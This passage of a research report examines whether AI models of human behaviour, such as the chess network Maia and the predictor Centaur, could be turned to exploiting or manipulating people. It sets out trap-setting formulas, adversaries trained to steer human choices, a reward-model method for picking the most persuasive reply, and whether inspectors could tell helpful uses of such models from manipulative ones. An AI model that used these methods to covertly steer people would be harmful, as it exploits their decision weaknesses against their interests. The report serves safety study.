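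The parameters of such models also have a meaning outside the game. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, older adults planned about 0.3 steps less far ahead than younger ones in a task that involved choosing jumps between planets. Researchers have to choose what counts as a step, though, because planning depth has no unique definition. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* acknowledges this, and measures depth by how many items a person plans to collect, from one to eight, in a path-finding puzzle. Maia's only comparable setting is the player's rating, which combines all the differences between weak and strong players.

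Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, tried to model players' thinking explicitly in order to predict their moves. They argue that Maia "does not explicitly model the cognitive processes" behind human decisions. From chess textbooks they took eight basic strategies, such as controlling the center and castling early, and three advanced ones, such as attacking and pinning pieces. They wrote a small program to track each strategy through a game, added counts of how often each kind of piece had moved, and trained simple classifiers on the results. They used only the openings of 5,000 games between players rated 1200 to 1600.

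Skidanov and colleagues' classifiers scored about 80% to 84%, against 47% to 53% for a Maia network they retrained on openings. But the task was to say whether a person had played a given move, and the training data had equal numbers of played and unplayed moves. Random guessing would be right half the time on a similarly balanced test. Either Maia did no better than chance, or its figures measure something else, such as how often it picks the right move out of all the legal ones, which is far harder. When the researchers instead estimated how likely each move was, they could not match Maia. Their features are easier to interpret than Maia's, but they describe textbook advice, which may not be the player's reason for a move. Someone who castles early may be following a principle, copying an opponent, or playing the only opening they know.

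A model with an explicit psychological variable can still be a poor model of human psychology. In *Ailed*, Resendez Prado (2026) gave a chess engine a single number for its mood, which makes it play worse under stress, but he says he did not test it against people.

### Centaur and its critics

The changed-task test is hard to run on Maia. Maia can be given new positions, but always in ordinary chess. Its input can't specify that the position contains a trap, that a draw would be enough to win the tournament or that the players have money at stake. People would adjust their play if told any of these things. Popov (2023) proposes a very strict version of the test for theories of memory, in which a convincing theory must predict exactly what an individual will do in any new memory task, without refitting to that task.

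A language model can at least read a description of a new task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used one to build Centaur, which predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They turned 160 experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then continued training Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, to predict only the words that recorded a person's response. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, 0.15% of the total.

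The main test used 10% of the participants in each experiment, who were held back from training. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. Centaur was then tested on experiments that differed from the training data. The figures are average penalties, −log *p*, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialized cognitive model |
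|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options with unknown payoffs | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

If these are natural logarithms, Centaur typically gave a new participant's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. The comparison somewhat favors Centaur because each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur was given all of a participant's earlier choices and could adapt to that person.

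The changes to the tasks are also modest. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the training data included similar choices among two options and among more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain, but Centaur did not clearly beat chance there, though it improved on Llama. The questions came from an American law school admission test, which offers five answers per question. If the experiment did too, assigning each answer an equal probability would score 1.61.

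Binz and colleagues reported other signs that Centaur resembles people. Its internal activations predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's training included no brain data. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also predicted people's response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' did.

Bowers and colleagues (2025, *Centaur: A model without a theory*) accept that the dataset is valuable but reject the conclusions that Binz and colleagues drew. They object that Centaur never faced severe tests. They also argue that it lacks the basic limits of human minds, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives it absurd instructions. They add that even if Centaur did behave like a person, predicting behavior successfully would not explain it.

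*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) develops the last point. Any serious theory of memory rules out in advance that memories become easier to recall as time passes, or that long lists are easier to remember than short ones. Centaur's training method would fit data with those patterns as readily as real data, so Orr and colleagues call Centaur a model of behavior without cognition. They also point out that people did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur reads a text version that no human participants have tried. In a go/no-go task, for example, people have to hold back a response they are about to make, and it isn't clear what corresponds to that in text.

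*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects, much as Block did, that a test of outputs can rate a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one equally. It accuses Centaur's developers of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, not what they are made of, but they also care about the inner states that lead from input to output, so judging by outputs alone is closer to behaviorism.

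Orr and colleagues' argument would also support the statistical view of Maia, but it applies more to the training method than to the trained network, a distinction they insist on elsewhere. The method can fit almost anything, whereas a network trained on people has become specific to people. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur a task from an earlier study, predicting the choices of either people or an artificial agent in simple economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent. Similarly, a trained Maia gives low probability to moves that people rarely play. The remaining objection is that the network learned from data which moves people avoid, so it doesn't explain why they avoid them.

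The worry that a model works like a lookup table is more serious for Centaur than for Maia. Binz and colleagues trained about 105 million of Centaur's parameters, roughly ten for every choice in the data, whereas each Maia network had about 80 moves per parameter. Orr and colleagues count about 7,000 parameters per choice, but that overstates the problem because it includes parameters that were not trained. Centaur could still have memorized its training data, so its results on new participants and new tasks matter more than its fit to that data.

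Binz and colleagues also showed how an opaque predictor can help to build an explicit theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. A language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. As a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed showed that people sometimes sided with the best expert against the majority. A rule that combined the two considerations scored 71.7, which is as good as Centaur, and it is easy to understand. Psychologists could use Maia in the same way, by looking for human moves that it predicts and a planning model misses, but this would not make Maia a theory of thought.

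### Whether safety depends on the answer

Maia is best described as a model of the moves people choose in ordinary chess, including their mistakes, and not of how they choose them. That distinction matters a great deal in psychology but much less to the concern about manipulation. Someone trying to win a player's queen needs to know, for example, that 60% of similar players fall for a particular trap. The figure is equally useful whether it comes from a theory of chunks, a network or Block's table. The table would be the best of the three for choosing traps, although it is worthless as psychology. A system can therefore fail the test of internal steps completely and still help someone exploit people's errors.

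The internal steps still matter to some safety concerns. A network that has learned only which choices people make in familiar situations may fail when a manipulator invents a new one, whereas a model that got the steps right could predict how people would respond to it. If Centaur really does behave implausibly under odd instructions, that limits what anyone could do with it, although developers may reduce the problem with more varied data. Kumar and Garrabrant also raised the possibility that a detailed model of a person might suffer. Most people would say that a lookup table cannot suffer, and it is hard to see how a list of move probabilities could, but the question would be more serious for a system that reproduced human thought step by step.

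However, an inspector looking inside a general system for models of people would easily recognize a component that estimated someone's planning depth or how often they overlook a threat. A network that reached the same predictions through steps unlike anything in human thought would be harder to identify, but just as useful to anyone who wanted to exploit those predictions.

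## From predicting mistakes to causing them

Anyone who wants to profit from other people's mistakes needs some idea of when they will happen. The Maia team worked on this problem to help people, since a program that can predict where they tend to go wrong could warn them. Alongside their move predictors, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move in a given position would be a blunder.

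These networks trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from Lichess games. The test positions came from a later month and included equal numbers of both, so guessing would be right half the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also received details such as the players' ratings, the time left on each clock and Stockfish's score for the position.

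Prediction became easier when the team asked about groups instead of individuals. For positions that more than 10 players had faced, the networks had to predict whether over 10% of those players blundered, and the best network was right 76.9% of the time. A group's blunder rate is steadier than one player's choice on a given day. But the test contains almost no middlegame positions.

The team also tried to forecast blunders with the move predictors themselves. These were good at predicting the likely move but, at least in 2020, much worse than the dedicated networks at predicting whether a mistake was coming.

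### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, had already studied what makes a mistake predictable. They used only positions with six or fewer pieces, because computers have solved all of these and stored the results in tables. This let them define a blunder exactly, without an engine's evaluation, as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Their main dataset was 24.6 million decisions in these positions by amateurs on an online chess server.

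They compared three kinds of information for predicting blunders, namely the difficulty of the position, the skill of the player, and the time the player has left. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, difficulty alone gave 75% accuracy, the two players' ratings 55%, and the time left 53%. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve on 75%.

Most of that came from a single number, which they call the blunder potential. It is the share of legal moves that are blunders, so a position with 20 legal moves of which 18 throw away the win has a blunder potential of 0.9. This number by itself gave 73%. Anderson and colleagues found that the actual blunder rate roughly follows a simple rule, in which a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With β for the blunder potential, the rule gives

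$$\text{blunder rate}=\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for players in top international tournaments. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%. A top player therefore errs more often when nine in ten moves are blunders than an amateur does when half are.

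Skill does matter, and the low figure for ratings partly comes from mixing very different positions. When Anderson and colleagues analyzed 25 positions with many recorded blunders, holding the exact position fixed each time, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and adding the clock raised this to 63%. They also found a few positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which no one could infer from ratings alone.

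Blunder potential comes from the rules of chess and contains no information about people, so a self-play engine could use it to manipulate an opponent by steering them toward dangerous positions. Without human data, though, the engine could not predict which of the 18 bad moves would look tempting. Anderson and colleagues left open whether strong players already steer weaker ones this way.

These accuracy figures also overstate how useful the forecasts would be in real games, where blunders are much rarer than in a balanced test. Of the 6.6 million decisions behind the 75% figure, about 300,000 were blunders, or under 5%. If a forecaster is right 75% of the time about both blunders and other moves, only about one in eight of the positions it flags will produce a blunder. That is nearly three times the usual rate, but still too low to predict a particular mistake with confidence.

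### From a forecast to a trap

An exploiter doesn't have to wait for dangerous positions, because it chooses the moves that lead to them. Let *a* be a move it could play, *r* a possible reply, *p*(*r* | *a*) the probability that a move predictor gives to that reply, and *w*(*a*, *r*) the exploiter's chance of winning after both moves. Its best choice, looking one reply ahead, is the move with the highest value of

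$$V(a)=\sum_r p(r\mid a)\,w(a,r)$$

A conventional engine instead assumes the opponent will find the reply that is worst for the engine. The only new quantity in the sum is *p*, which a predictor like Maia supplies, while any strong engine can supply *w*.

Suppose White can play a sound move that gives a 0.56 chance of winning, or set a trap. If Black answers the trap correctly, White's chance is 0.48, and if Black falls for it, 0.90. When Black errs with probability *e*, the trap is worth

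$$0.48(1-e)+0.90e=0.48+0.42e$$

Against a player who errs 40% of the time this comes to 0.648, so the trap is better. Against a player who errs 5% of the time it comes to 0.501, and White should play the sound move. The trap breaks even at *e* = 0.08/0.42, or about 19%. A conventional engine never plays it, because against the best reply the trap scores 0.48 and the sound move scores 0.56.

White's capture in the opening trap from the start of this report wins a pawn even if Black sees the whole idea, so a self-play engine would play it with no model of Black. Only traps that leave the player worse off when they fail require an estimate of whether the opponent will fall for them. Chess programmers call setting such traps speculative play. In a forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), one poster explained why an engine in trouble may do better to allow a forced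 checkmate than to give up a rook. Even a grandmaster might miss the mate if it begins with a sacrifice and nothing hints at it, but winning with an extra rook is easy.

An exploiter can estimate the sum without predicting the exact reply, by considering several replies at once. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicts the move actually played 57.1% of the time, but Tarun Kumar S reports that the player's move is among Otter's five most likely choices 91% of the time. Evaluating five replies to each candidate move would therefore cover most of what a person might do.

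The exploiter does need a decent estimate of how likely the mistake is. If the predictor gives the mistake a 25% chance and the true chance is 15%, White sets the trap expecting to score 0.585, averages 0.543, and would have done better with the sound move. If the predictor underestimates the chance, White passes up traps that would have scored better than the sound move. Large mistakes are the moves Maia predicts worst, so the calculation depends on the least reliable part of the network's output.

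A model of the individual opponent can help White more than a model of the population. Suppose White meets two kinds of opponent equally often, one that errs 40% of the time and one that errs 5% of the time. If White can't tell them apart, the average error rate is 22.5%, and setting the trap for everyone yields about 0.575, slightly better than the sound move. If White can tell them apart and sets the trap only for the first kind, the average rises to 0.604. In this invented example, modeling the population adds 1.5 percentage points, and modeling the individual adds another 3.

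### Agents that plan around a weaker player

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built agents that do almost exactly this calculation, although their main interest was in cooperation. In one of their games, each side is a team of one strong and one weak program, and a coin flip before every move decides which of the two plays. The weak program on both teams was the Maia network trained on players rated 1100. The agent closest to the formula had access to the other three programs. It simulated the next two moves, one by each side, for every outcome of the coin flips and chose the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

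Teams led by this agent scored 66.5% against teams led by Leela, although the agent scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. It won the team game by changing how the weak programs played. Its Maia partner lost an average of 3.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, while the identical Maia on the other team lost 4.21. To achieve this, the agent played slightly worse moves than Leela, losing 1.37 points per move compared with Leela's 1.16.

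Hamade and colleagues then separated two immediate effects. "Tricking" is the extra loss that a move causes in the opposing Maia's next move, which was 1.38 points for this agent. "Helping" is the loss that a move prevents for its own Maia partner, which was 0.61 points when the weak opponent moved in between and 1.88 when the strong one did. The agent produces both effects by maximizing a single expected value, which goes up when the opponent errs and also when the partner doesn't.

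The results got worse as the agent's model of the weak player became less exact. In the main experiment the model was perfect, because the agent planned with the same network it was playing against. Hamade and colleagues also tried 23 weak players that were personal models of real Lichess users. Against these, the agent planned with the ordinary Maia of the nearest rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, leaving about a fifth of its original margin above 50%, though it still won significantly in 18 of the 23 cases. Some agents designed around the 1100 network also failed when paired with the 1900 network. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these agents play poor moves to set traps and end up worse off when the stronger player doesn't fall for them.

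Agents designed around Maia lost when the weak player was a shallow Stockfish with the same playing strength as the 1100 network, so equally weak players can need different traps. None of these experiments involved live human opponents, and Hamade and colleagues name testing against them as a natural next step.

### Giving odds to grandmasters

The evidence from real people comes from odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. A player who starts without a queen loses against perfect defense, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for preferring one move to another. It can win only if the opponent makes mistakes.

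Standard versions of Leela were poor at this. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes how play deteriorated quickly as the handicap grew, even with contempt, a setting that makes the engine expect a weaker opponent. The developers then trained a network further on games at knight odds, where one side starts without a knight. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes the opponent in these games as an engine "emulating strong human play". The new network then played an unofficial 18-game match at knight odds against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier engine at these odds and this speed had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters.

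Faster games favor the engine. Grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He lost six of the ten games with 3 minutes per player plus 2 seconds a move, and none of the other four. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. He also lost at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5, and drew a match at queen odds with even less time on the clock, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

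The most recent public test ended in March 2026. Leela played without its queen against opponents who lacked only a knight, and Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat it over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that at 3 minutes plus 1 second a move, only Jeffery Xiong, who is among the world's elite, won, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to an even score. Leela often steered toward closed positions in which people could not see how to make progress without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

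People also adapted. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he credited his success to earlier practice against the queen-odds bots. Results at larger handicaps are less consistent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records one win, three draws and one loss for Leela playing without both knights, although three of the five games were against underrated juniors.

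#### Exploiting errors without human data

Another improvement to the odds bots used no human data, so these results may not show what a model of people can do. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that an ordinary tree search plays worse at queen odds if it runs for too long. A deeper search finds the opponent's best defense to every idea and gives the idea up, although a real opponent might never find that defense.

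His solution limits how well the simulated opponent can choose its replies. On each of the opponent's turns, the search explores replies for a small number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of those visits. If it has tried reply A three times, and B and C once each, it assumes from then on that the opponent plays A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, even if it later finds that B refutes the plan. The engine still searches its own turns as deeply as before. The frozen shares serve as *p*(*r* | *a*) in the expected-score sum, but they come from the engine's early search instead of from records of human play.

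Joshi tested this at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the engine's win percentage.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

Joshi reports that the odds bots gained about 150 rating points against people online once they used the new search. A player rated 150 points above an opponent scores about 70%. It is still hard to compare exploitation learned from human play with exploitation learned purely through self-play, because the bots' networks had practiced against an imitation of strong human play. But a crude stand-in for a fallible opponent evidently helps a lot in chess.

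### Poker and the cost of exploiting

Poker researchers have studied the risks of exploitation more systematically. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins a quarter of a point per round on average, while playing at random breaks even. But an opponent who notices the pattern can switch to scissors and win every round.

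In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed computing a poker program's strategy against an opponent who follows the learned model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays as well as possible against the program. A higher probability lets the program win more from the modeled weakness but protects it less if the model is wrong. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that in some repeated games a player can exploit an opponent with no long-run risk, by staking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away.

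The best-known poker result did not rely on opponent models. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Sandholm, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017 by approximating a strategy that nobody can exploit. It used its opponents' play mainly to find gaps in its own strategy. A program doesn't need an opponent model in a game where an unexploitable strategy already wins, but at queen odds sound play alone should lose, so to win it has to assume something about its opponent's mistakes.

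### Steering people in simple tasks

In their 2020 paper, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested whether a learned model could steer people in tasks that, unlike chess and poker, mostly don't look like a contest. In each of three experiments, they trained a network on records of people doing a task, so that it predicted each person's next choice from the choices and outcomes so far. Then they trained an adversary by trial and error against this model, entirely in simulation, and used it on new human participants.

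In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might hold a reward. The adversary placed the rewards to steer participants toward one of the squares, the target. It had to give both squares the same number of rewards over 100 rounds, but participants still chose the target about 70% of the time.

The adversary did this only by choosing when rewards appeared. It placed rewards on the target square early on, until the participant began to prefer it. It then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the model predicted the participant would choose the target, so the participant rarely collected them. Every reward was real, and the participant saw the outcome of every choice.

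In another task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. By reordering the symbols, the adversary raised errors by almost 25%. In the last task, participants invested money with a trustee who decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible and another to leave both sides with equal amounts, and both largely succeeded with real people.

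These experiments fill a gap left by Hamade and colleagues, whose agents played only against networks. An adversary trained against a model may learn to exploit flaws that people don't share, and those tricks would fail on real participants. In these experiments, enough of the tricks worked on people. But the tasks were short and very simple, and the adversary controlled nearly everything the participants experienced, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on people who have time to think, can walk away, or suspect that somebody is steering them.

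### Is a chess trap manipulation?

This report uses "manipulation" to mean steering a person's choice by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. A trap chosen using the expected-score sum fits that description, but philosophers usually define manipulation more narrowly.

Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that should govern them. A player who sets a trap hopes that the opponent will form a false belief, such as that a piece is free to take, so the trap seems to qualify. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether a trap fits this definition, because both players can see the whole board and know that the other is trying to win, but the trap works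 only if its target overlooks the point of the move. Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation need not be hidden, and that a manipulator chooses an influence because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. Almost every strong chess move would then be manipulative, which suggests that Klenk did not write the definition with contests in mind.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues discuss four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They characterize a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The phrase "as though" lets us apply this characterization without deciding whether a program really has intentions.

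We can use the numbers in the trap example to test for intent, by asking whether the program would still choose the move if the person were not going to err. Below an error rate of 19% it switches to the sound move, so the expected mistake is its reason for setting the trap. In the opening trap, White's move is good anyway, so by the same test there is no such intent. The program also has an incentive to cause the mistake, since it gains when the person errs. The program's trap is partly covert, for the reasons just given, and the harm is slight, because the person loses a game.

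A speculative trap therefore meets most of the conditions for manipulation, and it seems reasonable to call it that in a descriptive sense. It is acceptable because the opponent agreed to a contest in which each side tries to make the other go wrong. People have volunteered for this in large numbers, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports 698,000 games at queen odds alone. But that agreement is between people and is part of the setting, and nothing in the program depends on it. The same calculation would work just as well on someone who had never agreed to play, as the task with the two squares comes close to showing.

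### Testing the closeness claim

Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a modest bug could turn a model of people into a manipulator. In chess we can check how much would have to change for that to happen.

Maia on its own is not close to being a system that exploits people's mistakes. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of its training penalty, the network would learn to avoid the moves that people play, and its output would be useless for trapping anybody. Maia also doesn't choose moves based on how someone will respond, so a bug couldn't corrupt that choice. To turn it into an exploiter, a developer would have to deliberately add an engine to evaluate the results and a rule for picking moves. This isn't much work, since the agent that scored 66.5% needed no training beyond that of the existing networks.

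A program that already chooses its actions by predicting people's reactions needs very little change to go from predicting mistakes to causing them. A practice program for beginners might compute *V* for several reasonable moves and choose the lowest, which gives the student the best chance. Facing a student who errs 40% of the time, it prefers the sound move at 0.56 to the trap at 0.648. If someone reverses the sign so that it chooses the highest *V*, it sets the trap every time, using the same predictor and evaluations. Similarly, the two trustees trained by Dezfouli and colleagues practiced against the same model of investors, and one was fair and the other greedy only because their goals differed.

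So the evidence supports the claim for systems that act on their predictions of people, including well-meant ones such as tutors and teammates, but not for pure predictors. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model is therefore broader than their argument about bugs supports.

Odds engines can exploit people's mistakes without human data, so leaving out human models may not keep a system far from exploiting people. Joshi's search improved results against people by assuming an opponent who thinks less deeply, and the blunder potential identifies dangerous positions from the rules alone. This approach suits chess unusually well because an engine can work out from the rules what counts as a mistake and how serious it is. But Maia-based agents failed when paired with a shallow Stockfish, which suggests that the details of someone's errors matter for targeted traps. Nobody seems to have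 measured how much human data adds by running the same odds engine against the same players with different sources for *p*, such as Maia, the engine's own shallow search and a plain count of possible blunders.

Garrabrant's later version of the claim, that an inspector would struggle to tell legitimate uses of a human model from manipulative ones, holds up better. An inspector who found the Maia network inside the agent that Hamade and colleagues built would learn that the agent predicts a weak player's moves, but not whether it uses those predictions for or against that player. Tracing the calculation further would not give a single answer, because the agent helps one copy of Maia and tricks the other in the same game.

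## Whether knowledge of players carries over to persuasion

The agents that Hamade and colleagues built influence an opponent only through the moves they play. Most worries about AI manipulation are about words, such as an argument that wins over a voter or an overseer. To persuade someone in conversation, a system has to read what they write, reply in writing, know something about the subject, and tend to pick replies that change their mind.

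### What a chess-only network can output

*Amadeus* counts 4,352 scores per position for a network of Maia-3's design, one for each pair of starting and destination squares (64 × 64 = 4,096) plus 256 for pawn promotions. A second output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The network takes in piece positions and two ratings, so nobody could ask it a question.

Allie comes closest to modeling something other than moves, because it also predicts thinking time and can resign. Zhang and colleagues found that it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of those where the player carried on. Resigning depends partly on how a person judges their own chances, so Allie has learned a little about that judgement, but only in chess.

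These networks also don't pursue a goal through their output. Training penalizes wrong predictions of the next move and the game's result, but it doesn't reward a network for bringing about any result. A developer could make Maia exploit its opponents at chess by adding an engine and a rule for picking moves. A system that persuades people would need far more: language, facts, an estimate of how each possible reply would change the listener's opinion, and a rule that picks replies by that estimate. These added parts would do the persuading, and the chess network could contribute only if what it had learned about a player helped them argue with that person. That depends on how much a persuader gains from knowing its listener, and on whether chess reveals anything useful about them.

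### What makes language models persuasive

The largest experiments on the first point were about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in final ratings between them and a control group that had no such conversation. On average, a conversation took nine minutes and shifted opinion by 9.4 points.

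The team varied several features of the models at random and compared how much each one added.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation in the original training | 1.59 |
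| Reward model choosing replies, companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Further training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

#### A predictor of persuasion

The reward model in the table works much like the trap-setting program in the previous section. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. With *h* for the conversation so far and *r̂* for the predicted change, it sent

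$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_k\}}\hat r(h,m)$$

This is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense because it predicts what people find convincing. It raised a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The method gains more when the drafts differ more. If the true effects of 12 drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the predictions correlate with them at ρ, the chosen draft beats the average one by about 1.63ρ*s*. When the drafts are nearly identical, *s* is small and even a perfect predictor gains little. The reward model helped the companies' finished models less, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because those models write more uniform replies.

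#### Facts did more than knowledge of the listener

The models argued under eight different sets of instructions. The most effective was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Two of the others depend on learning about the listener. "Deep canvassing" means drawing out the person's views before arguing, and "moral reframing" means fitting the case to their values. Both did worse than the basic instruction.

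Across the sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a large open model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

The team supplied personal data in three ways. In the simplest, the model saw the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In the other two, the team added details such as age, education and party, and used the data to train either the persuading model or the reward model. On average across the three, personal data added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no single method added more than 1 point.

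That comparison understates what a persuader gains from knowing its listener, because the models without personal data still read everything the person wrote, over seven turns on average, and could adapt to it. The 0.43 points measure only what personal data added beyond that.

### A larger effect, and a correction

Another experiment seemed to show that personal data matters much more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The main measure was the odds that the participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human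 opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

In the last row, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive (1.812 out of 2.812). But that figure mixes the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data, an increase of about 49% (1.812/1.219). The original article reported this difference as significant (*P* = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error and gives the correct value as *P* = 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. It concludes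 that the comparison cannot establish an added advantage from personal data.

So the study is compatible with a large benefit from personal data or with none. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, although the persuaders who lacked it in that comparison were human.

A length limit might help to reconcile the two experiments. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't present many facts. Choosing the right argument for the person may matter more when there is room for only one, but neither study tested this.

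Smaller studies are also split. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological traits were effective in marketing, politics and health. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts said that tailoring to demographics had not helped in their own study, but that they expected other experiments to find gains. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tailored messages to the person, so there is not yet much evidence to pool.

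### Debate champions and canvassers

If persuasion depended mainly on insight into people, those who persuade for a living should do well against a language model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 listeners, reported in the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three experiments, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The AI was instructed to argue with information, and the description of its instructions mentions no personal data about the listener.

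| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI's result in their own experiment, so the lead in that row isn't exactly comparable with the others. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, but they did no better than the tournament's best amateurs. The debaters, who train to marshal evidence quickly, did slightly better than the canvassers, though the difference is within the margin of error.

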